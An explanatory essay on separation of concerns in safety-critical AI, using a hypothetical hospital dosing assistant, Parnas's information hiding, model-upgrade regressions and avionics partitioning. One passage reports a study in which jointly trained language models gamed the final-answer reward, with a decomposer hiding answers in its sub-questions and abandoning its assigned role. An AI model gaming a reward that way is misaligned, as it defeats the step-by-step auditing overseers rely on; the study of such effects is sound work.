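# Separation of concerns in safety-critical AI systems: what modular architectures do and do not assure

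## What is being separated, and what assurance means

Separation of concerns is the practice of dividing a problem so that people can work on one aspect of it at a time. A concern is one of these aspects, such as whether a program computes the right answer, whether it does so quickly enough, or who may use it. Engineers who build AI systems for hospitals, vehicles or aircraft often apply the idea by giving different jobs to different components. One component, usually a learned model, produces an output, another checks it, and a third coordinates the two and handles rejected outputs. The builders hope that this division makes the system safer than the model would be alone and makes its safety easier to demonstrate, but a design can make a system safer without making its safety easier to demonstrate.

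### Dijkstra's two essays

The phrase "separation of concerns" probably comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who used it in *On the role of scientific thought* (1974). Intelligent thinking, he wrote, means studying one aspect of a subject in depth while knowing that it is only one aspect. A programmer can examine a program's correctness and efficiency on different days, and ask separately whether anyone should want the program at all. Dijkstra wrote that this separation, "even if not perfectly possible", was the only technique he knew for ordering one's thoughts effectively.

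He also divided the job of making something that meets people's needs. One person states the properties that would meet those needs, and another makes a thing that has those properties. The specification is the interface between the two. Without an agreed specification, he argued, it is meaningless to ask whether a disappointing system has a bug or is a correct version of the wrong thing. A judge would face the same problem in a business dispute with no signed contract.

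Two years later, in *The Effective Arrangement of Logical Systems*, Dijkstra asked how concerns combine again after they have been separated. He took his answer from mathematical proof. A mathematician who proves a theorem from a lemma can later find a better proof of the lemma and leave the rest alone, because the theorem relies only on what the lemma asserts. Parts of a machine or program should fit together in the same way. The properties of the whole must follow from the properties of the parts, with no need to look inside them, so someone has to state those properties.

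He illustrated this with a short program that computes the remainder when c is divided by d. One loop keeps doubling a copy of d as long as the copy is smaller than c. Another loop halves the copy back down to d and, after each halving, subtracts it from the running remainder if it fits. Given c = 4 and d = 2, the program returns 2 instead of 0. A programmer can fix this by letting the doubling loop run once more when the copy equals c, or by rewriting the halving loop. Neither loop can be identified as the wrong one until someone states what must hold between them. If the copy must exceed the remainder when the doubling loop ends, the doubling loop is at fault.

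Dijkstra gave a practical example from the IBM 650, an early computer, in which one small loop of instructions blew a fuse. The maintenance engineer could argue that all programmers knew about the loop and should avoid it, and the programmers could answer that the manual did not mention it. Nobody could prove either the hardware or the software wrong, because the interface between them did not specify who was responsible for protecting the fuse. An interface in this sense covers everything one part may assume about another, including data formats, timing and the meaning of values.

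### The dosing assistant

In this example, a hospital uses a dosing assistant for drugs given by infusion. The system and its figures are invented. An orchestrator fetches the patient's record and passes it to a learned model, which proposes a dose. A checker compares the dose with limits for that drug and patient. A dose within the limits goes to the pump. If the checker rejects the dose, the orchestrator may let the model try again, and it refers cases that remain rejected to a pharmacist.

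The model here is the generator, which proposes an output or action. The checker is the verifier, which accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. The orchestrator decides what runs, with which data and permissions, how often to retry and what happens after a rejection. It is easy to overlook because it neither proposes nor checks, but it selects the record that the other two components work from.

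In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend an arrangement of this kind where a result is difficult to construct but simpler to check. Both work on the assurance of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control. Dosing seems to be a suitable task, because choosing a dose may mean weighing age, kidney function and half a dozen other drugs, while checking the dose against a limit takes little more than a table. They also look to architecture when a component is learned, because engineers have little detailed understanding of how such a component works, and testing it from outside gives very low confidence.

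Suppose that 1% of the doses the model proposes are harmful, and that the checker misses 5% of those.

Building the system in three parts is meant to provide three benefits. Failures should stay contained, because the checker stops bad proposals. Complexity should stay manageable, because the people who maintain the dose limits don't need to understand the model. Decisions should also be auditable, because an investigator can see what the model proposed, what the checker did with it and who dealt with the case afterwards.

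### Separation in thought, in code, at run time and between organisations

Whether the hospital gets any of these benefits depends on where its engineers separate the concerns. One option is to separate them only in the analysis. A pharmacist reviews whether the dose limits are medically right, and on another day an engineer asks whether the checker responds before the pump needs a value. This supports the claim that someone gave the limits full attention during the analysis, but it doesn't change the running system.

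In code, separation produces modules, which are parts that other parts use only through a stated interface. David Parnas wrote the classic account of how to choose them. If the interface stays the same, the hospital can install a newer model without anyone having to reread the checker's code. This kind of separation is meant to make systems easier to change and to limit how much any one person has to keep in mind.

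If a model and its checker run in the same process, a crash in the model also stops the checker, even if the interface between them is clean. To claim that a failing model cannot disable the checker, engineers need partitioning, which enforces the separation of memory, processor time and communication at run time. Partitioned parts still exchange data, and Dijkstra had a demanding test for how a part handles its input. The part must establish whether the input is legal, must not react to illegal input as if it were legal, and must not be damaged by it. If a part fails this test, he counted it and the part that supplies its input as one part. He gave the example of a printer with 27 commands, each coded in five bits. Five of the 32 bit patterns have no meaning, and if one of them can jam the mechanism, a programming error can wreck the printer. By the same test, a checker that crashes when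 the model writes "five" instead of 5 is not separate from the model.

Organisations can also divide concerns among themselves. For example, a vendor might train the model, the hospital pharmacy set the limits and an outside firm test the result. In Bloomfield and Rushby's account of safety engineering, verification is both technically and organisationally independent of development, to a degree that depends on how critical the system is. Organisational independence supports the claim that the people who judged the system fit for use did not build it, but it does not stop a crash from spreading.

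### Failure, hazard and the whole system

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause people attribute the error to. If someone enters a limit ten times too high in the checker's table, that entry is a fault, which lies dormant until a patient needs the drug. The checker then works with a wrong limit, which is an error, and if it passes a harmful dose, it has failed. A service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not describe what the system was for. For example, a checker that correctly enforces a table of adult limits still fails when the patient is a child.

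In the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a method of hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Losses include death, injury and anything else that stakeholders find unacceptable. They warn against listing component failures as hazards. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and so is "the checker misses a harmful dose". The hazard in the second case is that a patient receives more of the drug than they can tolerate. Another hazard is that a patient goes without a drug they need, which can happen if the checker rejects too many doses.

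Components can fail without creating a hazard, as when the checker stops a harmful proposal. Hazards can also arise when every component works. Leveson and Thomas describe car ferries in Washington State that could not unload because a rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement had triggered the device, though no part of any car had broken. In the dosing assistant, suppose the orchestrator fetches the last recorded weight, exactly as its specification requires, but the patient has lost twenty kilograms since. The dose and the limit are both right for the recorded weight but too high for the patient. Each component has met its specification, but the system has failed because its own specification was inadequate.

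For this reason Leveson and Thomas treat safety as an emergent property, one that comes from the way parts interact. Aviation certification fits that view. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby locate hazards in the environment, while Leveson and Thomas describe them as states of the system. Much of this difference comes from where they draw the system's boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly use "system" for the mechanism alone, while Leveson and Thomas include whatever its designers can control. On either account, it makes no sense to call a checker safe without specifying where it will operate.

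Bloomfield and Rushby go further and say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to failures in validating the requirements themselves, and cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software. They give no list of accidents to support this, and their claim concerns conventional software, which engineers know how to verify. Still, a hospital that spent its whole budget testing the checker against its table would be working on the part of the problem that aviation has handled best.

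### Assurance, safety cases and integrity levels

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has the properties its makers claim. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as "grounds for justified confidence", a phrase adapted from an international standard on assurance vocabulary whose current edition is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025). Justification matters because a system may be safe even though nobody has good grounds for believing it is. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want an assurance case to include judgements of both how safe the system is (for example, that it fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours) and how confident the assessors are in that figure (for example, 95%).

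An architecture can improve safety and confidence in that safety by different amounts. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that runs two independently developed components and compares their results. They think this probably makes the system significantly safer but adds much less to confidence, because we can't simply assume that the components fail independently, and the size of the benefit is very hard to measure.

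A safety case sets out the justification as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, takes its definition from a defence standard that ties the case to "a given application in a given environment". BSI's *safety case* (2023), a British vocabulary entry for automated vehicles, uses the phrase "acceptably safe", which allows for some remaining risk. NIST's *assurance case*, the entry for the more general term, also requires explicit assumptions. A case supports claims only about its stated use, so an argument that a system is safe for adults on a general ward gives no grounds for confidence in its use with newborns, even if the hospital runs the same code for both.

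An integrity level is a grade in a safety standard that sets how rigorously developers must work. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has four levels, of which level 4 is the highest. According to Omron's *How do the requirements of IEC 61508 change*, a manufacturer's guide, the standard separates what a safety function does from how likely the system is to perform it. The level expresses that likelihood as a probability of failure on demand or of dangerous failure per hour. Slides from the IEC (2022) explain why the level also affects the rigour of development. In the 1970s designers worried mainly about hardware that degrades at random, but as systems grew more complex, systematic failures such as wrong specifications, software errors and human mistakes needed much more attention.

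A level applies to a safety function. According to a note in the standard's definition, which the OPC Foundation reproduces, it is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component, though vendors may still advertise a component as "level 3". In the dosing assistant, the safety function might be "stop any infusion above the limit", which requires the checker, the orchestrator and the pump to work together.

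### One harmful dose in 2,000

With the two figures for the dosing assistant, a simple safety claim seems to follow. Out of 10,000 proposed doses, 100 are harmful. The checker stops 95 of these and misses five:

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one undetected harmful dose in 2,000.

That is twenty times better than the model alone. One team can measure the model and another the checker, and nobody has to test the two together. This is also the kind of rule Dijkstra asked for, in which a property of the whole follows from stated properties of the parts.

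The multiplication is correct if 5% is the share of this model's harmful doses, in this hospital, that the checker misses. The rate of missed harmful doses is P(harmful) × P(missed | harmful), and the second factor depends on which harmful doses the model produces. If the checker's developers measured 5% on harmful doses they made up, the multiplication is correct only if the checker misses the same share of the model's harmful doses in this hospital, which nobody has yet tested.

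Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which separate analyses of parts can be combined into a correct analysis of the whole. Each component must operate independently, but here the model and the checker read the same patient record, so one wrong body weight can cause errors in both. Each component must also behave the same way in the system as it does when examined alone, which is doubtful for a model tested on complete records but used on incomplete ones. There must be no feedback loops, but here the model tries again after each rejection, and every retry is another chance for a harmful dose to pass the checker. Finally, it must be possible to study the interactions in pairs and combine the results, but here the orchestrator handles everything that passes between the model and the checker.

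They add that software does not fail at random in the way such calculations require. The model's 1% rate of harmful proposals is an average over a particular group of patients. If most of those proposals concern people with failing kidneys, the rate on a renal ward could be many times higher, and a checker whose limits ignore kidney function would miss far more than 5% of the harmful proposals there.

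## Where to draw module boundaries, and how learned components cross them

Suppose the hospital decides that its dose limits should take kidney function into account. If the limits exist only in the checker's table, a pharmacist only has to change that table. But if the model's prompt and the orchestrator's referral rule also contain copies, someone has to find and change those too. The designers determined how many places would hold the limits when they drew the boundaries between modules.

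### Parnas's keyword index

By 1971, programmers could write modules separately and combine them into large programs. Yet Parnas (1971), in *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, remarked that the systems people most often cited as examples of trouble were highly modular. Textbooks of the time did not explain how to choose the modules, so he compared two ways of dividing the same small program.

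The program makes a keyword index. It reads lines of text, such as book titles, and forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "infusion pump safety" also becomes "pump safety infusion" and "safety infusion pump". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

In the first division, each module performs one processing step. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word. Other modules work out where each shift begins, sort the shifts and print them, and a control module runs the others in sequence. The programmers of all these modules need to know exactly how the characters are stored in memory.

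The second division adds a line storage module, and only its programmers need to know how the lines are stored. The other modules call functions that return, for example, the third character of the second word of line 5. The shift module offers similar functions for the shifted lines. Its users can't tell whether it keeps a table of shifts or works out each character on demand.

Parnas listed five decisions that a later programmer might want to change, and traced which modules each change would affect:

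| Decision that changes | Modules affected if each module is a processing step | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into a word | Every module | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifts instead of the shifts themselves | Shift, sorting, output | Shift |
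| Sorting the whole list at once | Sorting, output | Sorting |

David Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to start from a flowchart when dividing a system into modules. He proposed that designers instead list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and design each module to hide one of them from the others. He called this criterion information hiding.

Parnas's evidence was slight. He admitted that a good programmer could write the whole program in a week or two, so it is a poor stand-in for a large system. He traced the changes by reasoning instead of timing programmers as they made them. The second division needs many more calls between modules, so he expected it to run more slowly unless a special tool assembled the code. He also found that his own interface mistakenly fixed the order of the shifts, which ruled out a version that produces them already sorted.

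He also pointed out that the two versions might be identical once assembled into machine code. Information hiding helps people who change, document or read a program, but it does not replace partitioning at run time.

### Coupling, and concerns that no module can contain

Coupling is the extent to which modules depend on each other's details, so that changing one forces changes in others. In Parnas's first division, the memory layout couples every module. In his second, modules depend on each other only through functions whose interfaces a programmer can keep the same while rewriting the code that implements them.

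Some concerns affect many modules however the designers divide the system. Software engineers call these cross-cutting concerns, and logging and security are the usual examples. In the dosing assistant, the model, the checker and the orchestrator must all record what they did. The hospital can define the log's format in one module, but the other modules still need their own instructions to write to the log, and if a developer forgets one in the checker, the log will be incomplete. Access rights similarly apply wherever a component reads the patient record, and also to the log, which now contains patient data.

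### The dosing assistant under Parnas's test

The generator, verifier and orchestrator hide different decisions, which different people change at different times. The generator hides which model the hospital uses and how its developers trained it. The verifier hides the dose limits and how they depend on the patient, and the orchestrator hides how often to retry and when to call a pharmacist. The three modules work on each dose in turn, like the steps in a flowchart, and Parnas objected to using the order of steps as the criterion for dividing a system. But this division is better than the resemblance suggests, because a module that carries out one step can still hide a decision.

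However, no module hides the format of the patient record, so all three components depend on it, just as all the modules in Parnas's first division depend on the stored lines. If the record system switches from pounds to kilograms, someone has to check all three. Parnas's method would add a fourth module that returns, for example, the patient's latest weight in kilograms and the date of the measurement. With the date, the checker could also reject a weight that was a year old. But the model and checker would then share one more possible source of error.

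Assumptions about units are hard to confine to one module. Suppose the model proposes a dose rate of 5, meaning milligrams per hour, while the checker's limit is in micrograms per kilogram per minute. For a 70 kg patient, the proposal is about 1.2 in the checker's units. The conversion requires the patient's weight, so the modules need to share an assumption about the patient as well as the units.

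Replacing a model can change what its confidence score means without changing the score's format. Suppose the orchestrator refers any dose with a score below 0.8 to a pharmacist, because 80% of the old model's doses were right at that score. If only 60% of the new model's doses are right at the same score, the orchestrator still receives a valid number between 0 and 1, and it lets through doses that a pharmacist should have seen.

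When the components are language models, dividing work into steps can also make each step more reliable and easier to check. Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering*, wanted a model to find what had changed between two versions of a long specification. A single call that did everything missed instructions and invented content. They gave the model smaller tasks, and for one of them had it return only the identifiers of relevant sections, which ordinary code then fetched. Because the output was only identifiers, they could easily combine the answers of three models, which raised recall, the share of relevant sections found, to 0.79. A simple text-similarity check then raised precision, the share of returned sections that were relevant, to 0.87, with a small loss of recall. Those figures come from one pair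 of documents, and Cheng and colleagues warn that such checks don't remove all errors. The figures also don't measure how far a later change will spread, which is Parnas's question, and a design can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Why learned components strain interfaces

Parnas could define the functions of his line storage module in about two pages, but nobody can write such a definition for a model that proposes doses. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) warned that learned systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They argued that people turn to machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour in ordinary software without relying on data. The hospital needs the model because it can't write down the right dose for every patient.

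A model update can change behavior that nobody specified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 on requirements that prompts either stated or omitted. Performance fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce skimmable output, which a developer who had always received it might never have thought to request.

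Other parts of a system also adapt to a model's particular errors. Suppose the dosing model sets doses about 10% too high for patients over 80, and the pharmacy adds a rule that multiplies those doses by 0.9. When the vendor later corrects the model, the rule makes the doses 10% too low. Both changes were sensible at the time. Sculley and colleagues describe chains of such learned corrections, in which improving any single model makes the whole system worse. They also warn of undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, such as a stock-ordering program that reads the dosing assistant's log.

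"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" proposes the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input to a learned model changes, the weight the model gives to all its other inputs may change too. The paper extends this to training settings, data selection and almost any other adjustment. The principle is based on engineering experience, not measurements, and taken literally it is too strong, since many changes have no noticeable effect. But it does mean that engineers can't infer from an unchanged interface that the rest of the system will behave as before.

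### Better components, worse systems

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), an early experiment that tried to assign blame within a chain of learned components, studied a system that captioned photographs. A detector listed words for what it recognised, a language model used them to write 500 candidate captions without access to the image, and a reranker chose the best one. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had suggested the word with a low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence. Much as with Dijkstra's two loops, it is hard to say which component was at fault, because nobody had stated what the components required of one another.

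Nushi and colleagues tested which component of an image-captioning system would improve the captions most if fixed. They paid crowdworkers to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and had workers rate the resulting captions. Across 1,000 images, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory. Correcting the detector's output raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model's to 59.3% and correcting the reranker's to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

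Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers deleted "computer" from the detector's list of objects because it was wrong. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. The complete set of repairs was cheap to run, at $1,850, but the method works only where people can read and correct what passes between components.

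In that experiment, the other components stayed the same. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, retrained the other components after each upgrade and still found that improving one model could make the whole system worse. Their system, a kind that a self-driving car might use, estimated distances from a pair of cameras and passed them to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. The first model estimated disparity, which is how far a point shifts between the left and right images and is greater for nearby objects. A new version of this model reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21.

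Wu and colleagues tried two designs of detector. For cars, average precision, a standard score for detection, fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one design and from 33.6 to 32.8 with the other. For pedestrians it fell from 34.4 to 27.6 with the first design and hardly changed with the second, although the second did get worse at placing pedestrians on a map seen from above. To explain this, they divided the error that a detector could in principle avoid into three terms:

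avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error remains even if an ideal detector uses the first model's output. The approximation error arises when no detector of the chosen design can use that output fully. The estimation error arises when there is too little training data to find the best detector of that design. An upgrade can make detection worse if any of these errors grows.

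The upstream error probably grew for cars. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most cars were far away. The test counted pedestrians only within 20 metres, where the new model was better, so the pedestrian detector should have improved. But it had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers trained it on nearby pedestrians alone, the upgrade helped, and the score with the first design rose from 30.5 to 34.2.

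The drop for cars is only about one point, and the new model was better only on a measure that gave little weight to distant objects. With perfect distances, the first car detector would have scored 68.1, so the first model's accuracy clearly matters. The problem was that nobody had told the people improving that model which distances mattered for which uses.

### Model upgrades in 2025 and 2026

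Neither of those systems contained a modern language model, but replacing the language model inside an agent can have similar results. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) tested scientific research agents with GPT-5, which was then new, in place of earlier models. A generic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools did much better, but most of their specialised agents did worse. They suggest that GPT-5's developers may have tuned it for the generic way of working, but they didn't test this.

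Average scores can also hide what an upgrade breaks. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 benchmark items, 50 times each. Xu and Wu counted a model as reliably worse on an item only if the difference was statistically significant and the chance of a correct answer had fallen by at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average on a hard mathematics benchmark rose by 7.3 points, but performance became reliably worse on 6% of the items. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking but almost the same when the marking ignored small formatting differences. A person might not notice such differences, but a program that expects an exact format would fail. They deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent, so the share of affected items would probably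 be smaller in easier work.

Upgrading a learned verifier can also make it wrong about cases it used to judge correctly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the earlier correct judgements, while a recent minor update of Gemini Flash lost only 2.3% with one of the prompts tested. A hospital that used a learned checker therefore could not assume that a generally better model would catch everything its predecessor caught.

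Stored text creates another dependency. If the dosing model keeps notes on each patient, its replacement will read notes that a different model wrote. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) found that an agent's performance changes when it inherits another model's history, usually improving if the earlier model was stronger. The results are consistent with the new model picking up its predecessor's behaviour but don't establish that as the cause. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends treating an upgrade as a memory migration and testing the new model on the old notes.

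### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to keep a fixed version of a model until someone has tested its successor. Sculley and colleagues recommend this for unstable inputs, but the fixed copy goes out of date and engineers may have to maintain several versions. With a commercial model, the vendor also decides how long the old version stays available. Going back to the old version can also lose correct results. In the study of relevance judgements, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements Llama 3 had got right, while moving back lost 21.8% of those Llama 3.1 had got right.

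Engineers can also specify more in the interface. Sculley and colleagues object to passing bare numbers between components and want each prediction to include information about the model that produced it and how the prediction should be used. Wu and colleagues suggest constraining the outputs themselves, for example by calibrating scores so that 0.8 always means right 80% of the time. Engineers must redo the calibration for each model, and it may not hold for a different group of patients. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a stated maximum error for each range of distances would have flagged the upgrade, but an engineer must already know that distant objects matter to write one, and formal contracts between components have the same limitation.

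Tests of the whole system can reveal dependencies that nobody thought to state. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a framework for research agents, advises users to rerun its evaluation suite after every change of model. These reruns exposed two defects in the system and one in the evaluation code that accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. The effort can be considerable. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and a couple of weeks once it had a structured procedure. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent until it passes revalidation, but a hospital that did this would need another way to set doses in the meantime.

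Running each test once isn't enough. Xu and Wu cite earlier work on smaller models in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. Their own study took 45,000 calls per model. Testing only the cases most at risk would take fewer calls, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that identified them across tasks. Rare failures are the hardest to test for. If an upgrade doubled the dosing assistant's rate of undetected harmful doses from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, then 2,000 test cases would on average produce two such doses instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A checker that reliably stopped every harmful dose would remove the need for most of this testing, though a worse model could still delay treatment because the checker would reject more of its doses.

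Joint training adjusts all the components together to improve the final result, as some developers of automated driving do. Wu and colleagues explain that this is often impractical because a cloud provider may own one of the models, teams may retrain on different schedules, or a model may serve thousands of others with conflicting needs.

Even where joint training is practical, it can undo the division of labour between modules. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained a system in which one language model split a question into smaller questions and a much weaker one answered them. The reward depended only on the final answer. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of the first model's questions that contained the answer also rose, from 14% to 60%. Adding a penalty for departing from the assigned role removed 86% of the accuracy gain, though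 this varied considerably between runs.

They had chosen a weak second model partly to encourage this behaviour, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other systems. In a second system, a model that was supposed to answer from retrieved documents came to rely on its own memory. The role penalty reduced accuracy less there, from 45% to 38%. Cao and colleagues note that both systems lost properties their designers had wanted, such as the ability to audit each step or to change the answers by updating the documents. If the hospital trained its model together with a learned checker in this way, the 1% and 5% error rates measured beforehand would no longer apply to either component.

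## Keeping a failure inside one module

In the 1990s, most airliners had a separate computer for each control function, such as the autopilot or the flight management system. The functions exchanged data but shared little else, so a fault in one was unlikely to damage another. This was expensive because most functions also needed spare computers, and a large aircraft could carry as many as 50 processors. Manufacturers began to consider running several functions on shared computers. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) examines how to do this without losing the protection that separate computers provided.

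On a shared computer, one program can overwrite another's memory or take processor time that another needs. The Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when keyboard input overflowed the memory set aside for it into memory used by a critical flight control function. Partitioning is meant to prevent such accidents. Rushby's "Gold Standard" requires a partitioned system to contain faults as well as a system in which each partition has its own processor, devices and wires to the others. A program should then behave the same whatever the programs in other partitions do, except for the effects of intended messages.

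Without partitioning, a fault in a trivial program could disable a critical one, so developers would have to build every program on a shared computer as rigorously as the most critical one. Partitioning doesn't help if the processor itself breaks. A function with its own computer would be just as vulnerable, and the remedy in either case is a spare computer.

Dividing functions too sharply can also be dangerous. In older aircraft, the autopilot controlled pitch and a separate autothrottle controlled engine thrust, although pitch and thrust each affect both speed and flight path. The two systems often interfered with each other, especially in turbulence, and engineers added special modes that sometimes confused pilots. Rushby attributed this division largely to historical accident and linked the resulting confusion to fatal crashes. He hoped that shared computers would let designers coordinate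 such functions and use partitioning to contain their faults.

### A kernel that imitates separate machines

Rushby had worked on the same problem earlier, in computer security. Many secure systems of the time relied on a security kernel, a small trusted program that enforced one policy on the whole machine. A typical policy stopped programs from copying secret information into less secret files. But a program that managed the printer had to read everyone's files, so it ran at the highest level of secrecy, and the policy then stopped it from deleting less secret files after printing them. Designers exempted such programs from the policy, so they had to verify those programs as well as the kernel. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) wrote that this combination of a kernel and exempt programs "does not represent a separation of concerns but a confusion of the same".

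He proposed that designers first imagine each component on its own machine, with only the necessary wires between them. One of his examples is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. A "red" component receives the readable text and passes it through an encryption unit to a "black" component, which sends it on. The two components must also exchange addressing details in readable form, so a second wire connects them directly, and a simple censor on that wire checks that only these details pass. The red software is too large to verify, but nobody has to verify it if the encryption unit and the censor are its only routes to the network.

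A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one processor. It keeps the components apart and provides the permitted channels, while the policy on what may pass stays in components such as the censor. To define success, let X be the state of the whole computer, and let R(X) and B(X) be the parts of that state that belong to red and black. If the computer performs an operation for red and moves from state X to state Y, the kernel must satisfy two conditions:

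R(Y) = r(R(X))

B(Y) = B(X)

Here r is the operation red would have performed on its own machine. The first condition means that the effect on red is the same as it would be on that machine, and the second means that nothing changes for black. Rushby's four other conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

A permitted message from red to black breaks the second condition, so Rushby "cut" each permitted channel on paper. Where red wrote to a shared memory location and black read from it, he replaced that location with two, one for each component. If the components are then completely isolated, the original system had no channels except the ones he cut.

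A British defence laboratory built a kernel of this type that occupied only about 5,000 words of memory. Its designers kept it small partly by leaving out scheduling, so each program ran until it gave up the processor. Rushby considered this acceptable for security, since the machine did only one job, but noted that it affected reliability. On a computer controlling an infusion pump, a program that never gave up the processor would be a safety problem.

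### Memory and channels

The kernel gives each partition its own region of memory. A hardware component called the memory management unit checks every address a program uses against tables that only the kernel can change. If the dosing model tries to write to the checker's table of limits, the hardware blocks it. When the kernel switches partitions, it saves the processor's register contents and loads those of the next partition, so each program can resume where it stopped.

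The kernel can set up a permitted channel as a buffer that one partition can write to and another can read. Rushby recommended a separate buffer for each pair of partitions, because two senders sharing one could overwrite each other's data. The receiving program has to handle anything the sender might write, at any time the sender is running.

Devices need similar protection. The Clementine spacecraft was lost after a software fault sent garbage over an unchecked connection, and the receiving device interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters. Rushby proposed having a separate partition control such a device and check each command. In the dosing assistant, that partition would be the only software able to operate the pump.

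### A schedule in which one program overruns

Memory protection doesn't stop a program from keeping the processor too long. The simplest protection against this is a fixed schedule, which gives each partition the same slots in every cycle. ARINC 653, an avionics standard for the interface between applications and an operating system, supports such schedules. Suppose the hospital runs the dosing assistant on a bedside computer with one processor, which repeats the following cycle every 100 milliseconds (ms). The figures are invented, and the example ignores the time the kernel needs to switch partitions.

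| Slot | Partition | Longest run in testing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Checker | 12 ms | 20 ms |
| 20–70 ms | Model | 45 ms | 70 ms |
| 70–90 ms | Orchestrator | 15 ms | 90 ms |
| 90–100 ms | Log | 6 ms | 100 ms |

The checker examines the dose that the model proposed in the previous cycle. If an unusual patient record made the model need 80 ms, and every program ran until it finished, the model would keep the processor until 100 ms. The other three programs would then miss their deadlines. The orchestrator would finish at 115 ms and the log at 121 ms, and the checker would finish its next run at 133 ms, although it was due at 120 ms.

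With partitioning, the kernel sets a timer before it starts the model. At 70 ms the timer interrupts the model, so the orchestrator starts on time and finishes at 85 ms. The log finishes at 96 ms and the checker at 112 ms. All three meet their deadlines. The model does the remaining 30 ms of its work in its next slot and finishes at 150 ms, 80 ms late.

The other programs must still cope with a missing dose. If the model's buffer still contains the previous proposal, the checker might approve it a second time. In *Modular Certification*, Rushby (2001) mentions the common precaution of setting a value to zero after reading it, so that the reader can tell whether a new one has arrived. He also advises against making a program wait for another to acknowledge a message. If the orchestrator waited for a reply from the model, it would stop whenever the model did, even though the kernel gave the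 orchestrator its full processor time.

Locks cause a similar problem. Suppose the model has locked the patient record when its slot ends. The kernel can break the lock, but the model may have left the record half updated. In his 1999 report, Rushby concluded that partitions should not share such resources directly. A separate partition should own the record and handle requests so that one program's behaviour can't affect the service another receives.

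Fixed slots also waste time. The checker usually finishes with at least 8 ms left in its slot, which the model can't use. Schedules that give processor time to whichever task is most urgent waste less, but they make it harder to show that every task will always meet its deadline.

### Rules in cars, medical devices and chemical plants

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term "freedom from interference" to mean that a failure in one element can't cause a failure in another that would violate a safety requirement. Engineers consider interference through memory, timing and the exchange of information. They can put software of different integrity levels on one processor if they can show that the less critical software won't interfere with the more critical. Otherwise they must develop all of it to the highest level involved.

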